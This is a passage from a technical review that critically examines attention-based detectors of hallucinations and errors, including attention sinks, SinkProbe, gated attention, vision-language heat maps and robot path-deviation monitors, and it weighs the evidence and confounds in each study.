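A monitor could also track attention to the prompt over time. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses "fatigue" as an analogy for the way a model's text deteriorates as it gets longer. Its Fatigue Index combines three signals: falling attention to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, next-token probabilities that are unusually concentrated or spread out, and the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt. Attention has the largest weight, 0.40.

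Attention to the prompt can fall without any deterioration. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 200-token prompt, the first 64 prompt tokens get 0.32 of the attention at the start and 0.20 after 120 more tokens. Marwah and colleagues list this dilution among the causes of fatigue.

OPT-2.7B, a model from 2022, generated 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens. Over a whole text, the rank correlation between the index and repetition was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. From the first 20 tokens alone, it was about 0.4, so the index gives only a weak early warning. In separating the most repetitive quarter of texts on HotpotQA from the rest, the full index had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.954 for next-token entropy alone and 0.929 for distance alone.

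Attention alone scored 0.307. Since the score treated low attention as a warning, the repetitive texts tended to have more attention on the prompt. Marwah and colleagues defend attention's large weight in the index by arguing that it reflects whether a model follows instructions, but their tests measure repetition. They state that the index does not cover hallucinations or factual errors. The study therefore offers no evidence that falling attention to the prompt predicts a loss of grounding.

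### Attention without use

A model can attend to the right sentence and still contradict it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined hallucinations by Llama-2-7B-Chat in RAGTruth. They divided each source into spans and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote the false phrase. GPT-4o judged that this span conflicted with the response in 77.5 percent of cases, so checking for a low context share would have missed many of these errors. A comparison with randomly chosen spans would make the figure easier to interpret, since several parts of a short document may bear on the same mistake.

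Sun and colleagues think that the model usually retrieves the information and loses it later. They converted the hidden state before and after each feed-forward network into next-token probabilities and measured the difference. In later layers, these networks changed the probabilities more when the model was hallucinating, which suggests that facts learned in training were overriding the source. They also tested text that the source did support. When they replaced the attention scores of 32 heads that copy tokens with random numbers, the probability of this text fell much more than when they did the same to neighbouring heads. Amplifying five late feed-forward networks tenfold also lowered it more than amplifying their neighbours. These experiments show that the components matter for supported text, though a tenfold change is far outside normal operation.

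Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, found a similar pattern in the output. When a model answered wrongly despite having the right document, the correct first token was still among its ten most probable choices in 66 percent of cases. They also trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens in a source from each token's share of the attention within that source, with an AUROC above 0.99. But they built the training and test data from questions that the model got right only once it had the source, so the result shows that some heads attend to a word the model is about to copy, without showing that attention to a word ensures the model will copy it.

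The reverse mistake, as in the Berlin example, is to credit the source for an answer that came from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) links this risk to overlap between retrieved documents and training data. The labels used to test Lookback Lens and AggTruth record whether the generated text agrees with the source, so an answer from memory that happens to match counts as supported. A high AUROC on such labels therefore doesn't prove that a score measures grounding.

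### Use without attention

Information from the source can also reach the answer through other tokens. Suppose a prompt contains a passage followed by a question, and the early layers copy the relevant facts into the representation of the final question mark. As the model generates the answer, a head in a later layer might put 0.7 of its attention on the question mark, 0.1 on the passage and 0.2 on generated tokens. The context share is then 0.1, even though the answer may depend entirely on the passage.

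*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes something close to this in GPT-2, a model from 2019. In layers 7 to 11, the researchers set the hidden states of nearly all tokens to zero, keeping only the full stops and question marks, and the model still answered questions well. When they removed only these punctuation marks, performance collapsed. In Gemma, by contrast, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

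*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from a prompt consistently lowers performance, even when GPT-4o chooses the deletions to preserve the meaning. This is weaker evidence that these tokens store information, because deleting them also makes the text less natural.

These results complicate the choice between AggTruth and Lookback Lens. AggTruth counts only attention to the passage, which excludes the instructions and any attention sink outside the passage but misses facts that have moved into the question. Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, which includes those facts along with the instructions. Neither method counts attention to the answer as grounding, even when facts from the passage have moved there. If a model copies "21 yards" from a match report and repeats it in the next sentence, the second mention may draw on the first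 and still be grounded.

### Checking attention against removal

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a score called AT2. Each attention head gets one coefficient, and the score of a sentence or token is the sum of the attention it receives, weighted by these coefficients. Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict how the probability of the response changes when random parts of the source are removed. To remove a token, the method hides it from all later tokens in every layer, so its information can't reach the response indirectly through another token, such as a question mark.

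On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 matched methods that repeat the removals for every answer. Averaging attention over all heads did much worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini. Training AT2 requires about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

AT2's scores are better evidence of cause than a context share, but they have a narrower use. Training optimizes them to correlate with the effects of removing source text within each example, and multiplying all the scores in one example by ten would leave that correlation unchanged. The scores can therefore indicate which sentence mattered most to an answer, but a higher score for one answer than for another doesn't guarantee that the first depended more on the source.

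## Attention sinks and what hallucination detectors share

A monitor that adds up attention to a source, or measures how evenly attention spreads, has to account for tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model, goes to the marker that opens the text. Some methods treat such attention sinks as a nuisance. UQAC, for example, ignores the first token of the prompt. SinkProbe, a hallucination detector from 2026, instead uses only the strength of each head's sinks. Its developers argue that several older detectors also depend on sinks, though not by design.

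### How researchers found sinks

In 2019, researchers noticed transformer heads that put most of their weight on uninformative tokens, and described the pattern as "null attention" or a "no-op". Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to save memory, and named them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A chatbot stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, so keeping only the latest ones would save memory in a long conversation. When Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60, so the model needed something at the start of the text, but its content hardly mattered.

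Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus weight must still be assigned to some token. The first tokens are well placed to receive it because every later token can attend to them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 percent of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91 percent on random tokens. They then trained models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the models predicted text as well as before. A sink can therefore work without passing on any information. When they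 replaced the softmax in a model of 1 billion parameters with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, with only a small loss in performance.

### What sinks do for the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector changes almost nothing. One head in Gemma 7B, for instance, attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the example.

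To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect on the other tokens' hidden states. The change spread much further when they left out the opening marker. But leaving it out may also have impaired the model, which would confound the comparison. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

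Barbero and colleagues also predicted that larger models would need more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold of 0.3, found such a trend in only one of five model families. Training on longer texts has a clearer effect. Among Barbero and colleagues' models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

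If a high weight on the sink means a head is idle, an average over all heads of a large model mostly describes idle heads. But which heads are idle depends on the text. If different heads switch off when the model is wrong, the weights on the sink could help predict errors.

### The sink score and SinkProbe

The sink score of token k in one head is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

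$$s_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{i,k}$$

T is the number of tokens, and A_ik is the weight token i gives token k. Suppose a text has three tokens. The first can only attend to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. The second gives 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to itself. The third gives 0.6 to the first, 0.1 to the second and 0.3 to itself. The sink scores are (1 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77 for the first token, (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20 for the second and 0.30 for the third.

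*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses these scores in a detector called SinkProbe. SinkProbe computes the sink score of every token in every head, then keeps each head's highest few scores in descending order, without recording which tokens had them. The scores from all heads go into a logistic regression trained on answers labelled right or wrong. With ten scores per head, Llama-3.2-3B yields 6,720 numbers per answer. When Binkowski and colleagues added a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, the regression used between 1 and 4 percent of the numbers.

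The highest score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the opening marker. From the third-highest score down, the tokens come increasingly from the answer, especially on mathematics problems. Most of these tokens are special tokens, spaces, punctuation marks or parts of the answer format. Accuracy improves markedly as the number of scores used per head rises from two to five, and Binkowski and colleagues conclude that sinks in the answer are crucial for detection.

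Some of these tokens may not be sinks in any useful sense. In the three-token example, the third token ranks second even though no later token attends to it. The last token's sink score is always the weight it gives itself, and the scores of other late tokens are averages over only a few weights. A long answer also has more tokens that could rank at the top. The sorted scores can therefore contain information about an answer's length and format, both of which may predict errors even without attention data.

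### How other detectors relate to sinks

Several older detectors use the weight that each token gives itself. A head's attention can be written as a table with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. The diagonal entries are the weights that tokens give themselves. Tokens can't draw on later ones, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The table's eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries, and its determinant is their product.

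AttentionScore, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the logarithm of this determinant, divided by the number of tokens and averaged over the heads of a layer:

$$\text{AttentionScore}=\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln A^{(h)}_{ii}$$

H is the number of heads. For the three-token example, the score is (0 − 1.20 − 1.20)/3 = −0.80. Computing the score requires no labelled answers, and lower values are a warning sign. Binkowski and colleagues point out that strong sinks lower the score by drawing attention away from the diagonal. But attention to any other token lowers it too. A token with 0.1 of its attention on itself contributes the same amount whether the other 0.9 goes to one sink or to nine relevant words.

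The link is exact for a detector that Binkowski and other colleagues proposed in 2025. They treated attention as a network in which tokens are nodes and weights are connections, and used the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how things flow through a network. Here too all entries above the diagonal are zero, and each eigenvalue works out as

$$\lambda_k=s_k-A_{kk}$$

which is the sink score minus the token's attention to itself. In the example, the eigenvalues are −0.23, −0.10 and 0.

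The first token always gives itself a weight of 1, so subtracting self-attention keeps its eigenvalue from being positive, however much attention it gets from later tokens. The Laplacian detector keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it will usually leave out the first token. Binkowski and colleagues report that the top sink score, which often belongs to this token, is already a strong signal by itself. That may be one reason SinkProbe does slightly better than the Laplacian detector.

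The connection to topological methods is looser. Bazarova and colleagues (2025) define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight, merge the whole prompt into a single node, and measure the shortest network that connects every answer token to it. Suppose the first of two answer tokens gives a weight of 0.6 to one prompt token, while the second gives at most 0.2 to any prompt token but 0.5 to the first answer token. The shortest network then has length 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A short network should mean that the answer is close to the prompt. But if the prompt token with weight 0.6 is the opening marker, the answer looks close to the prompt even if it uses nothing in the document.

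Lookback Lens, which counts the whole prompt as source text, has a similar problem. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the opening marker, 0.2 to the other 499 tokens of the prompt and 0.2 to 50 generated tokens. The lookback ratio is 0.29, but without the marker it would be 0.09. A sink in the prompt raises the ratio, and a sink in the answer lowers it. (Binkowski and colleagues put attention to the answer in the numerator, which reverses these effects. For a trained classifier, this only flips the signs of the coefficients.) Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that no formula turns sink scores into lookback ratios. The two are related because a head that gives more weight to one token has less for the others.

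*HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the network of attention changes from layer to layer, and criticises earlier detectors for reducing attention to local features or single numbers.

Binkowski and colleagues describe sinks as a unifying signal behind these methods. The algebra supports this for the Laplacian detector. For the others, it shows only that sinks influence the result, which is true of almost any attention statistic when a single token can receive most of the attention weight. A stronger test would remove the sinks from the data and check whether each detector gets worse.

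### How well sink scores predict errors

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe with four models from 2024, of 3 to 12 billion parameters, on seven datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, except on one mathematics set, where a program checked them. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, compared with 0.64 to 0.77 for AttentionScore. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for the smallest and the largest model.

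| Detector | Uses labelled answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | No | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| AttentionScore's logarithms, one per head | Yes | 0.781 | 0.793 |
| Eigenvalues of attention | Yes | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| Eigenvalues of the Laplacian | Yes | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| Topological | Yes | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| Lookback Lens | Yes | 0.783 | 0.826 |
| SinkProbe | Yes | 0.799 | 0.830 |

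Most of SinkProbe's advantage over AttentionScore comes from training. On Llama-3.2-3B, fitting a classifier to the same self-attention weights raises the average from 0.688 to 0.781, and sink scores add only another 0.018.

SinkProbe's gains over the runner-up are usually close to 1 percent. On open-domain questions with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, SinkProbe scored 0.758 and the topological detector 0.754, while SinkProbe's score had a standard deviation of 0.016 across the five test splits. All the methods used the same splits, so the differences between them may vary less than that figure suggests, and SinkProbe's 23 wins in 28 comparisons are some evidence of a small real advantage. Its one clear win was on mathematical word problems with Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 0.879 and Lookback Lens 0.838.

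Tuning may account for part of the advantage. Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values, from 1 to 100, for the number of scores per head and reported the best one for each model and dataset. They did the same for the two eigenvalue detectors, but Lookback Lens and the topological method have no such setting. Those two were also at a disadvantage on questions without a document, because they are designed to check answers against a supplied text.

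The main comparison includes only attention-based detectors, so it doesn't show whether sink scores do better than token probabilities, hidden states or a simple count of the words in the answer. Such comparisons matter because simple baselines can score well. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier given only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.84 on one hallucination benchmark before they filtered the data. They had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read answers that other models had written, and added attention statistics to detectors that already used hidden states and output probabilities. Adding these statistics significantly improved the F1 score in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and model, and never significantly lowered it.

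Sink scores also take more computation than most attention statistics. Efficient software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. Volodichev and colleagues found that the software can accumulate entropy and the context share as it goes, because each depends on a single row. A sink score adds up a column, and each weight in the column is final only once the software has finished that weight's row, so the software has to go through the scores a second time. Even so, computing the statistics behind five detectors, including SinkProbe, slowed Qwen3-8B by only 16 percent on texts of 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent on texts of 35,000.

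### Do sinks cause hallucinations?

Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations occur when a model stops drawing broadly on its input and falls back on what it learned in training, and that sinks are a symptom of this shift. They argue that the informative sinks are those with long value vectors. Their evidence is that the probe's coefficients are largest in the middle layers, where the length of attention outputs also differs most between right and wrong answers. The pattern does not hold in some layers, and they call sink scores a correlational signal. They propose testing for causation by removing heads or discouraging sinks during training.

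Research on models that take images is no more conclusive. *SAGE* (2026) reports that hallucinations often appear within five tokens of a sink. But sinks are often punctuation marks, so much of any text lies that close to one. The finding needs a comparison with how often correct words appear within the same distance. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists some methods that reduce hallucination by moving attention away from sinks and others that do so by preserving them. If both work, a strong sink can't be a sign of hallucination in every attention head.

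### Models built to reduce sinks

Newer architectures can remove most of the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each attention head. From the current token's hidden state, the gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of the head's output and multiplies the two:

$$\tilde{y}=y\odot\sigma(xW_g)$$

Here y is the head's output, x is the hidden state, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can now set its gate near 0, so it no longer needs a sink.

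Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, and compared several kinds of gate.

| Gate | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate values for each head and entry | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 29.7% |
| Fixed after training, whatever the input | 36.4% |
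| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and it can close almost completely. This fits the idea that a sink acts as an off switch for the head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that gates that depend on the current hidden state eliminate sinks, while fixed gates do not. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared the main patterns of variation across token positions before and after the gate in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters. The gate weakened patterns closely aligned with sinks the most. After correcting for overall scale, these kept 74 percent of their strength, while other patterns kept 94.5 percent.

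Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating, but their models had only about 1 million parameters. (Their measurement software is also called SinkProbe and has nothing to do with the detector.)

Gating changes what an attention weight means for a monitor. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gate acts after the softmax, so the weights still add up to 1. Attention that used to go to the first token must therefore go to other tokens, some of which may be in the source text. If a head gives the source a weight of 0.5 and its gate multiplies the output by 0.02, the context share is 0.5, but the head passes on almost nothing. A heavy weight on the sink would have indicated an idle head in an ordinary model, but in a gated model that information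 is in the gate, which attention statistics don't measure. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so this would affect many heads.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of SinkProbe or any other attention-based hallucination detector on a gated model. Such a detector might still work, because lower-ranked sink scores could remain informative, but its coefficients would have to be relearned. The monitor that Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed for unseen models would be a natural one to try, but it also takes attention weights as input, so it would not account for the gates. Multiplying each head's attention weights by its gate values, or giving those values directly to the classifier, might recover some of the lost information.

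The gap matters because gated attention is already in use. Kim and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next, and Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in which only 24 of the 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 keep a fixed-size running memory, so they produce no softmax weights from which to compute a sink score, an entropy or a context share.

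## Attention to images and the correctness of answers

A vision-language model represents an image as a series of tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), an image encoder divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and produces a vector for each one. A small network converts these 576 vectors into tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. Each answer token therefore has an attention weight on every patch in every head. To draw a heat map, researchers usually average these weights over the heads of a layer and the tokens of the answer, rescale them to add up to 1, and lay them over the picture.

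The rescaling discards the total weight on the image, so an answer with 5 percent of its attention on the image can produce the same map as one with 60 percent. The map shows only how attention is distributed within the image, and people may trust an answer more when there is one bright spot on the relevant object. Mann and colleagues call the idea that focused attention indicates a more reliable answer than scattered attention the attention-confidence assumption.

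### Sharp maps and right answers

Mann and colleagues tested this assumption in two papers, from May and June 2026. Both report the same experiments, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Of the 3,090 questions, 1,000 came from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. Another 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench.

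Correctness had almost no correlation with either measure of focus, the entropy of the attention map or the number of separate bright regions, with a margin of error of about ±0.035. On POPE alone, where opposite trends in different tasks can't cancel out, the AUROC was also about 0.50 for each model.

Averaging over heads might have erased a signal. Suppose one head puts all its image attention on a single patch showing a dog's face, and another puts all of it on a single patch showing the dog's collar. Both heads have an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so the averaged map looks less focused than either head. Mann and colleagues therefore also tried using only the heads that contributed most to the output. The best combination of attention features explained less than 1 percent of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8 percent for PaliGemma.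 They count this as a failure too, although 8 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, compared with 0.43 for the study's best behavioural signal, agreement among ten sampled answers. The 8 percent figure was the best of several results, so luck may have inflated it.

They also trained classifiers on attention data. With 11 summary features as input, accuracy was 52 to 55 percent, close to chance. The better classifier mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.725, was a small neural network trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps for the POPE questions. Those maps were averaged over heads, so its score may not be the highest achievable from attention data. A probe on LLaVA's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.956.

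The hidden-state result needs some caution. A linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state scored only 0.620, less than the attention classifier, yet Mann and colleagues recommend probing LLaVA at its last layer (layer 31, counting from zero). The type of probe might explain the gap, since the May paper describes both probes as linear, while the June paper also mentions small neural networks.

The June paper also lists identical probe scores for POPE and LLaVA-Bench (0.956, 0.738 and 0.971 for the three models). Scores on such different benchmarks are unlikely to match to three decimals for all three models. The May paper gives PaliGemma 0.834 on LLaVA-Bench instead of 0.738, so the June figures are probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the attention correlations, but it makes the advantage of hidden states harder to judge.

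### What masking can show

Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features from the image, because accuracy fell when they masked the 30 percent of patches with the most attention. But masking any 30 percent of an image may remove something relevant, so the experiment needs a comparison with randomly chosen patches. Mann and colleagues ran random controls for removing neurons but report none for masking patches. The drops in accuracy show that the models needed something in the masked patches, but not that these patches mattered more than randomly chosen ones would have.

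Vankadaru and DuTell ran a similar control in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), but chose regions by content instead of attention. They used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and measured how strongly a model preferred "eagle" to "parrot". They tested eleven open models from 2023 to 2025 with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In ten of them, greying out the unexpected object weakened the preference for the pictured answer more than greying out everything else. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of at most 1.14. Blurring the object typically lowered the odds of the pictured answer by a factor of 1.8 to 6.8.

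Much stronger models also depend on the object. Vankadaru and DuTell gave cropped pictures to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models gave the image's answer 83 to 91 percent of the time when the crop contained the object, and 30 to 51 percent of the time when it was a random crop of the same size. Nobody outside the companies can compare these rates with the models' attention, because the weights aren't public.

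An image region can be essential to the answer even if attention to it doesn't predict errors. Suppose a model attends to the right object in each of 100 questions and answers 80 correctly. Hiding the object might reduce that to 50. But attention was the same for the 80 right answers and the 20 wrong ones, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The difference would have to come from what the model does with the information afterwards.

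### The right region and the wrong answer

Models often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models from 2024 and 2025 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the models' attention with boxes people drew around the evidence for each answer. This evidence was often a few words in a document, receipt or photograph. In later layers, image patches inside the boxes got more attention than other patches whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right text but invented a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training data.

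Liu and colleagues compared average attention for right and wrong answers, so it remains unclear how well the amount of attention on the evidence would separate right from wrong answers on individual questions. Their results do show that attention to the right region does not guarantee a right answer. Steering attention towards the image, or rewarding it in training, may therefore not improve answers.

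How well an attention map locates evidence depends heavily on which layers it includes. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, attention averaged over all layers ranked evidence patches above other patches with an AUROC of only 0.57. Liu and colleagues raised this to 0.79, mainly by using about 100 annotated images to choose the best tenth of the layers. An average over all layers can therefore look unfocused even when attention in some layers is focused on the evidence. These scores measure success at finding evidence, not at detecting wrong answers.

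The maps did locate useful information. When Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of the picture that got little attention, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is weaker evidence that the model's own attention had already located the relevant information, because for technical reasons the map came from Qwen2.5-VL, a much more accurate model.

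Liu and colleagues also found isolated bright patches in irrelevant places. They replaced any patch that had more than ten times the weight of every neighbour with the neighbours' average. Mann and colleagues describe no such filter, and these patches could distort their entropy scores. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was given a picture of a dog on a surfboard and answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, although its red collar was clearly visible. The map's entropy was 0.32, among the lowest 15 percent. A map with entropy that low has nearly all its weight on one or two patches, and a dog usually covers many more, so the low score may be due to an outlier. The model also gave "No" a probability of only 0.55, so its output already indicated doubt.

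Output probability was less helpful for a picture of three baseball players. LLaVA's attention formed three separate regions, but the model answered that there were four players and gave that answer a probability of 0.92.

Mann and colleagues suggest that such maps are out of date by the time a model answers. In LLaVA, attention over the image becomes much more concentrated at layer 2 and then hardly changes for 28 layers. This explanation may be right for LLaVA, but attention in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL develops differently and was just as useless for predicting errors.

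Prior expectations are another possible cause of errors. The models that Vankadaru and DuTell studied answered according to the image for 64 to 82 percent of the images that contradicted expectations, and did so less often when the expectation was strong or the image unclear. The researchers measured the strength of the expectation by asking the models the same question without the image. But expectation strength and image clarity together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation between cases, too little to predict individual errors.

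Vankadaru and DuTell also traced how evidence from the image reaches the answer. Between 53 and 74 percent of the way through the layers, it moved from the image tokens to the position where the model writes its answer, whether or not the picture contradicted expectations. They then took the 20 heads that pushed the output most strongly towards the image's answer and replaced their contributions with their average. In ten of the eleven models, this reversed 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image, compared with at most 6.5 percent for random heads in the same layers. If a few heads account for much of the image's influence on the answer, an average over all heads may hide it. But these heads were chosen by their effect on the output, so their attention weights may not reveal errors.

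### Entropy over objects

One problem with ordinary heat maps is that large objects cover many patches. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the 100 patches of a sofa, the entropy is 4.6 nats, although the model is attending to only one thing. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, therefore used a separate model to label each patch with a category such as "sofa" or "dog". They added up the attention within each category and computed

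$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

where p is a category's share of the attention on the image and C is the number of categories. The sofa now gives an entropy of 0. If half the attention moved to a dog, in a picture with four categories, the entropy would be ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5.

The paper's reliability score is the average of M(1 − E) over the heads in the middle layers, where M is a head's total attention on the image and E is the entropy of that attention across categories. The score doesn't separate the amount of attention from its concentration. A head with 0.4 of its attention on the image and an entropy of 0.5 scores 0.2, the same as a head with 0.2 of its attention on the image, all on one category. The score also ignores which category gets the attention, so a model that writes "cat" while attending only to a dog gets the best possible entropy.

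To test detection, Song and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 photographs and checked whether each object it mentioned was in the picture. Their method had an AUROC of 0.766 for the 7B model and 0.757 for the 13B model. These scores are moderately good, and far better than the 0.50 that Mann and colleagues found for their measures of focus. But the best existing method, which also uses attention in the middle layers, scored 0.749 and 0.747. Song and colleagues didn't report detection scores for M or E alone, so it is unclear how much the object categories contribute.

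M could predict hallucinations partly because it reflects how late a word comes in the description. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote descriptions of up to 64 tokens, 6.6 percent of the objects it mentioned were hallucinations. With a limit of 128 tokens, this rose to 13.3 percent, so objects mentioned later must have been wrong more often. Attention to the image also tends to fall as the text gets longer, for the same reason that the context share does.

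Song and colleagues also used the entropy to reduce hallucinations. While the model writes, they raise the attention scores of image patches before the softmax, and raise them more in heads with high entropy. In the 7B model, this lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 47.9 to 24.2 percent, but the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 percent. A slightly stronger setting reduced hallucinated descriptions to 2.6 percent, mostly because the model named fewer things, including only 37.8 percent of the real objects.

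Dividing the image into plain blocks instead of object categories reduced hallucinated descriptions only to 37.4 percent. This may not be evidence for the categories, because the entropy also sets the strength of the intervention, and the blocks may have done worse simply because their entropy values were lower. The results are extremely sensitive to strength. Lowering the strength setting from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the figure from 24.2 to 40.2 percent.

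### Attention monitors for robots

Two studies report that attention can be used to warn of a robot's mistakes. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied NaVILA, an 8-billion-parameter model that steers a robot using camera images and written directions. In a few of its 1,024 attention heads, attention moves from the start of the directions to the end as the robot advances. They chose the three of these heads whose attention changed most when the robot left its route.

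The monitor measures the entropy of these heads' attention, or how evenly they spread it, over the words of the directions, not over the image. It divides the current entropy by the average over the previous ten steps and raises an alarm if the ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Entropy that stays level also triggers the alarm, because its ratio is 1. A typical deviation in the data lasted only nine or ten steps, so the monitor mostly detects deviations that are well under way and doesn't predict them.

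In simulated buildings from the training data, the monitor caught 44.6 percent of the runs that went off course, with a false alarm rate of 11.7 percent. In new buildings, it caught 41.9 percent, with 9.6 percent false alarms. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving caught 29.6 percent in new buildings, with 5.9 percent false alarms. On a second dataset with more complex directions, the monitor caught 32.7 percent in new buildings, even though Jeong and colleagues had selected new heads for it.

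The monitor also looks precise at the level of single steps, but timing may explain some of that. In runs that went wrong partway, the robot typically stayed on course for six or seven steps, so an alarm that needs nine steps will tend to come after the deviation has begun, whatever it measures. In the training runs of this kind, 65 percent of steps were off course, so flagging every step would have given an F1 score of 0.79, higher than the monitor's 0.74. The monitor's precision was much better, at 93 percent compared with 65 percent for flagging every step. Comparing the monitor with an alarm based only on elapsed steps would show how much of its precision comes from attention.

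Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied robot arms that plan a series of movements from one set of camera images. Carrying out the whole plan saves computation, but the later movements may no longer suit the situation. For each planned movement, they measured the entropy of its attention over the image and instruction tokens. Their main model was π0.5 (2025), which plans 50 movements at a time.

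They compared the planned movements with a human operator's movements in the same situation. The rank correlation between entropy and error was 0.43, while the ordinary correlation was 0.19, because errors rose steeply near the maximum entropy. Later movements have both higher entropy and larger errors, but a correlation of 0.21 remained after a linear correction for position in the plan. In the quarter of movements with the highest entropy, the average error was 10.4 times as large as in the rest. That ratio isn't corrected for position, so it probably overstates how much entropy helps predict error once position is known.

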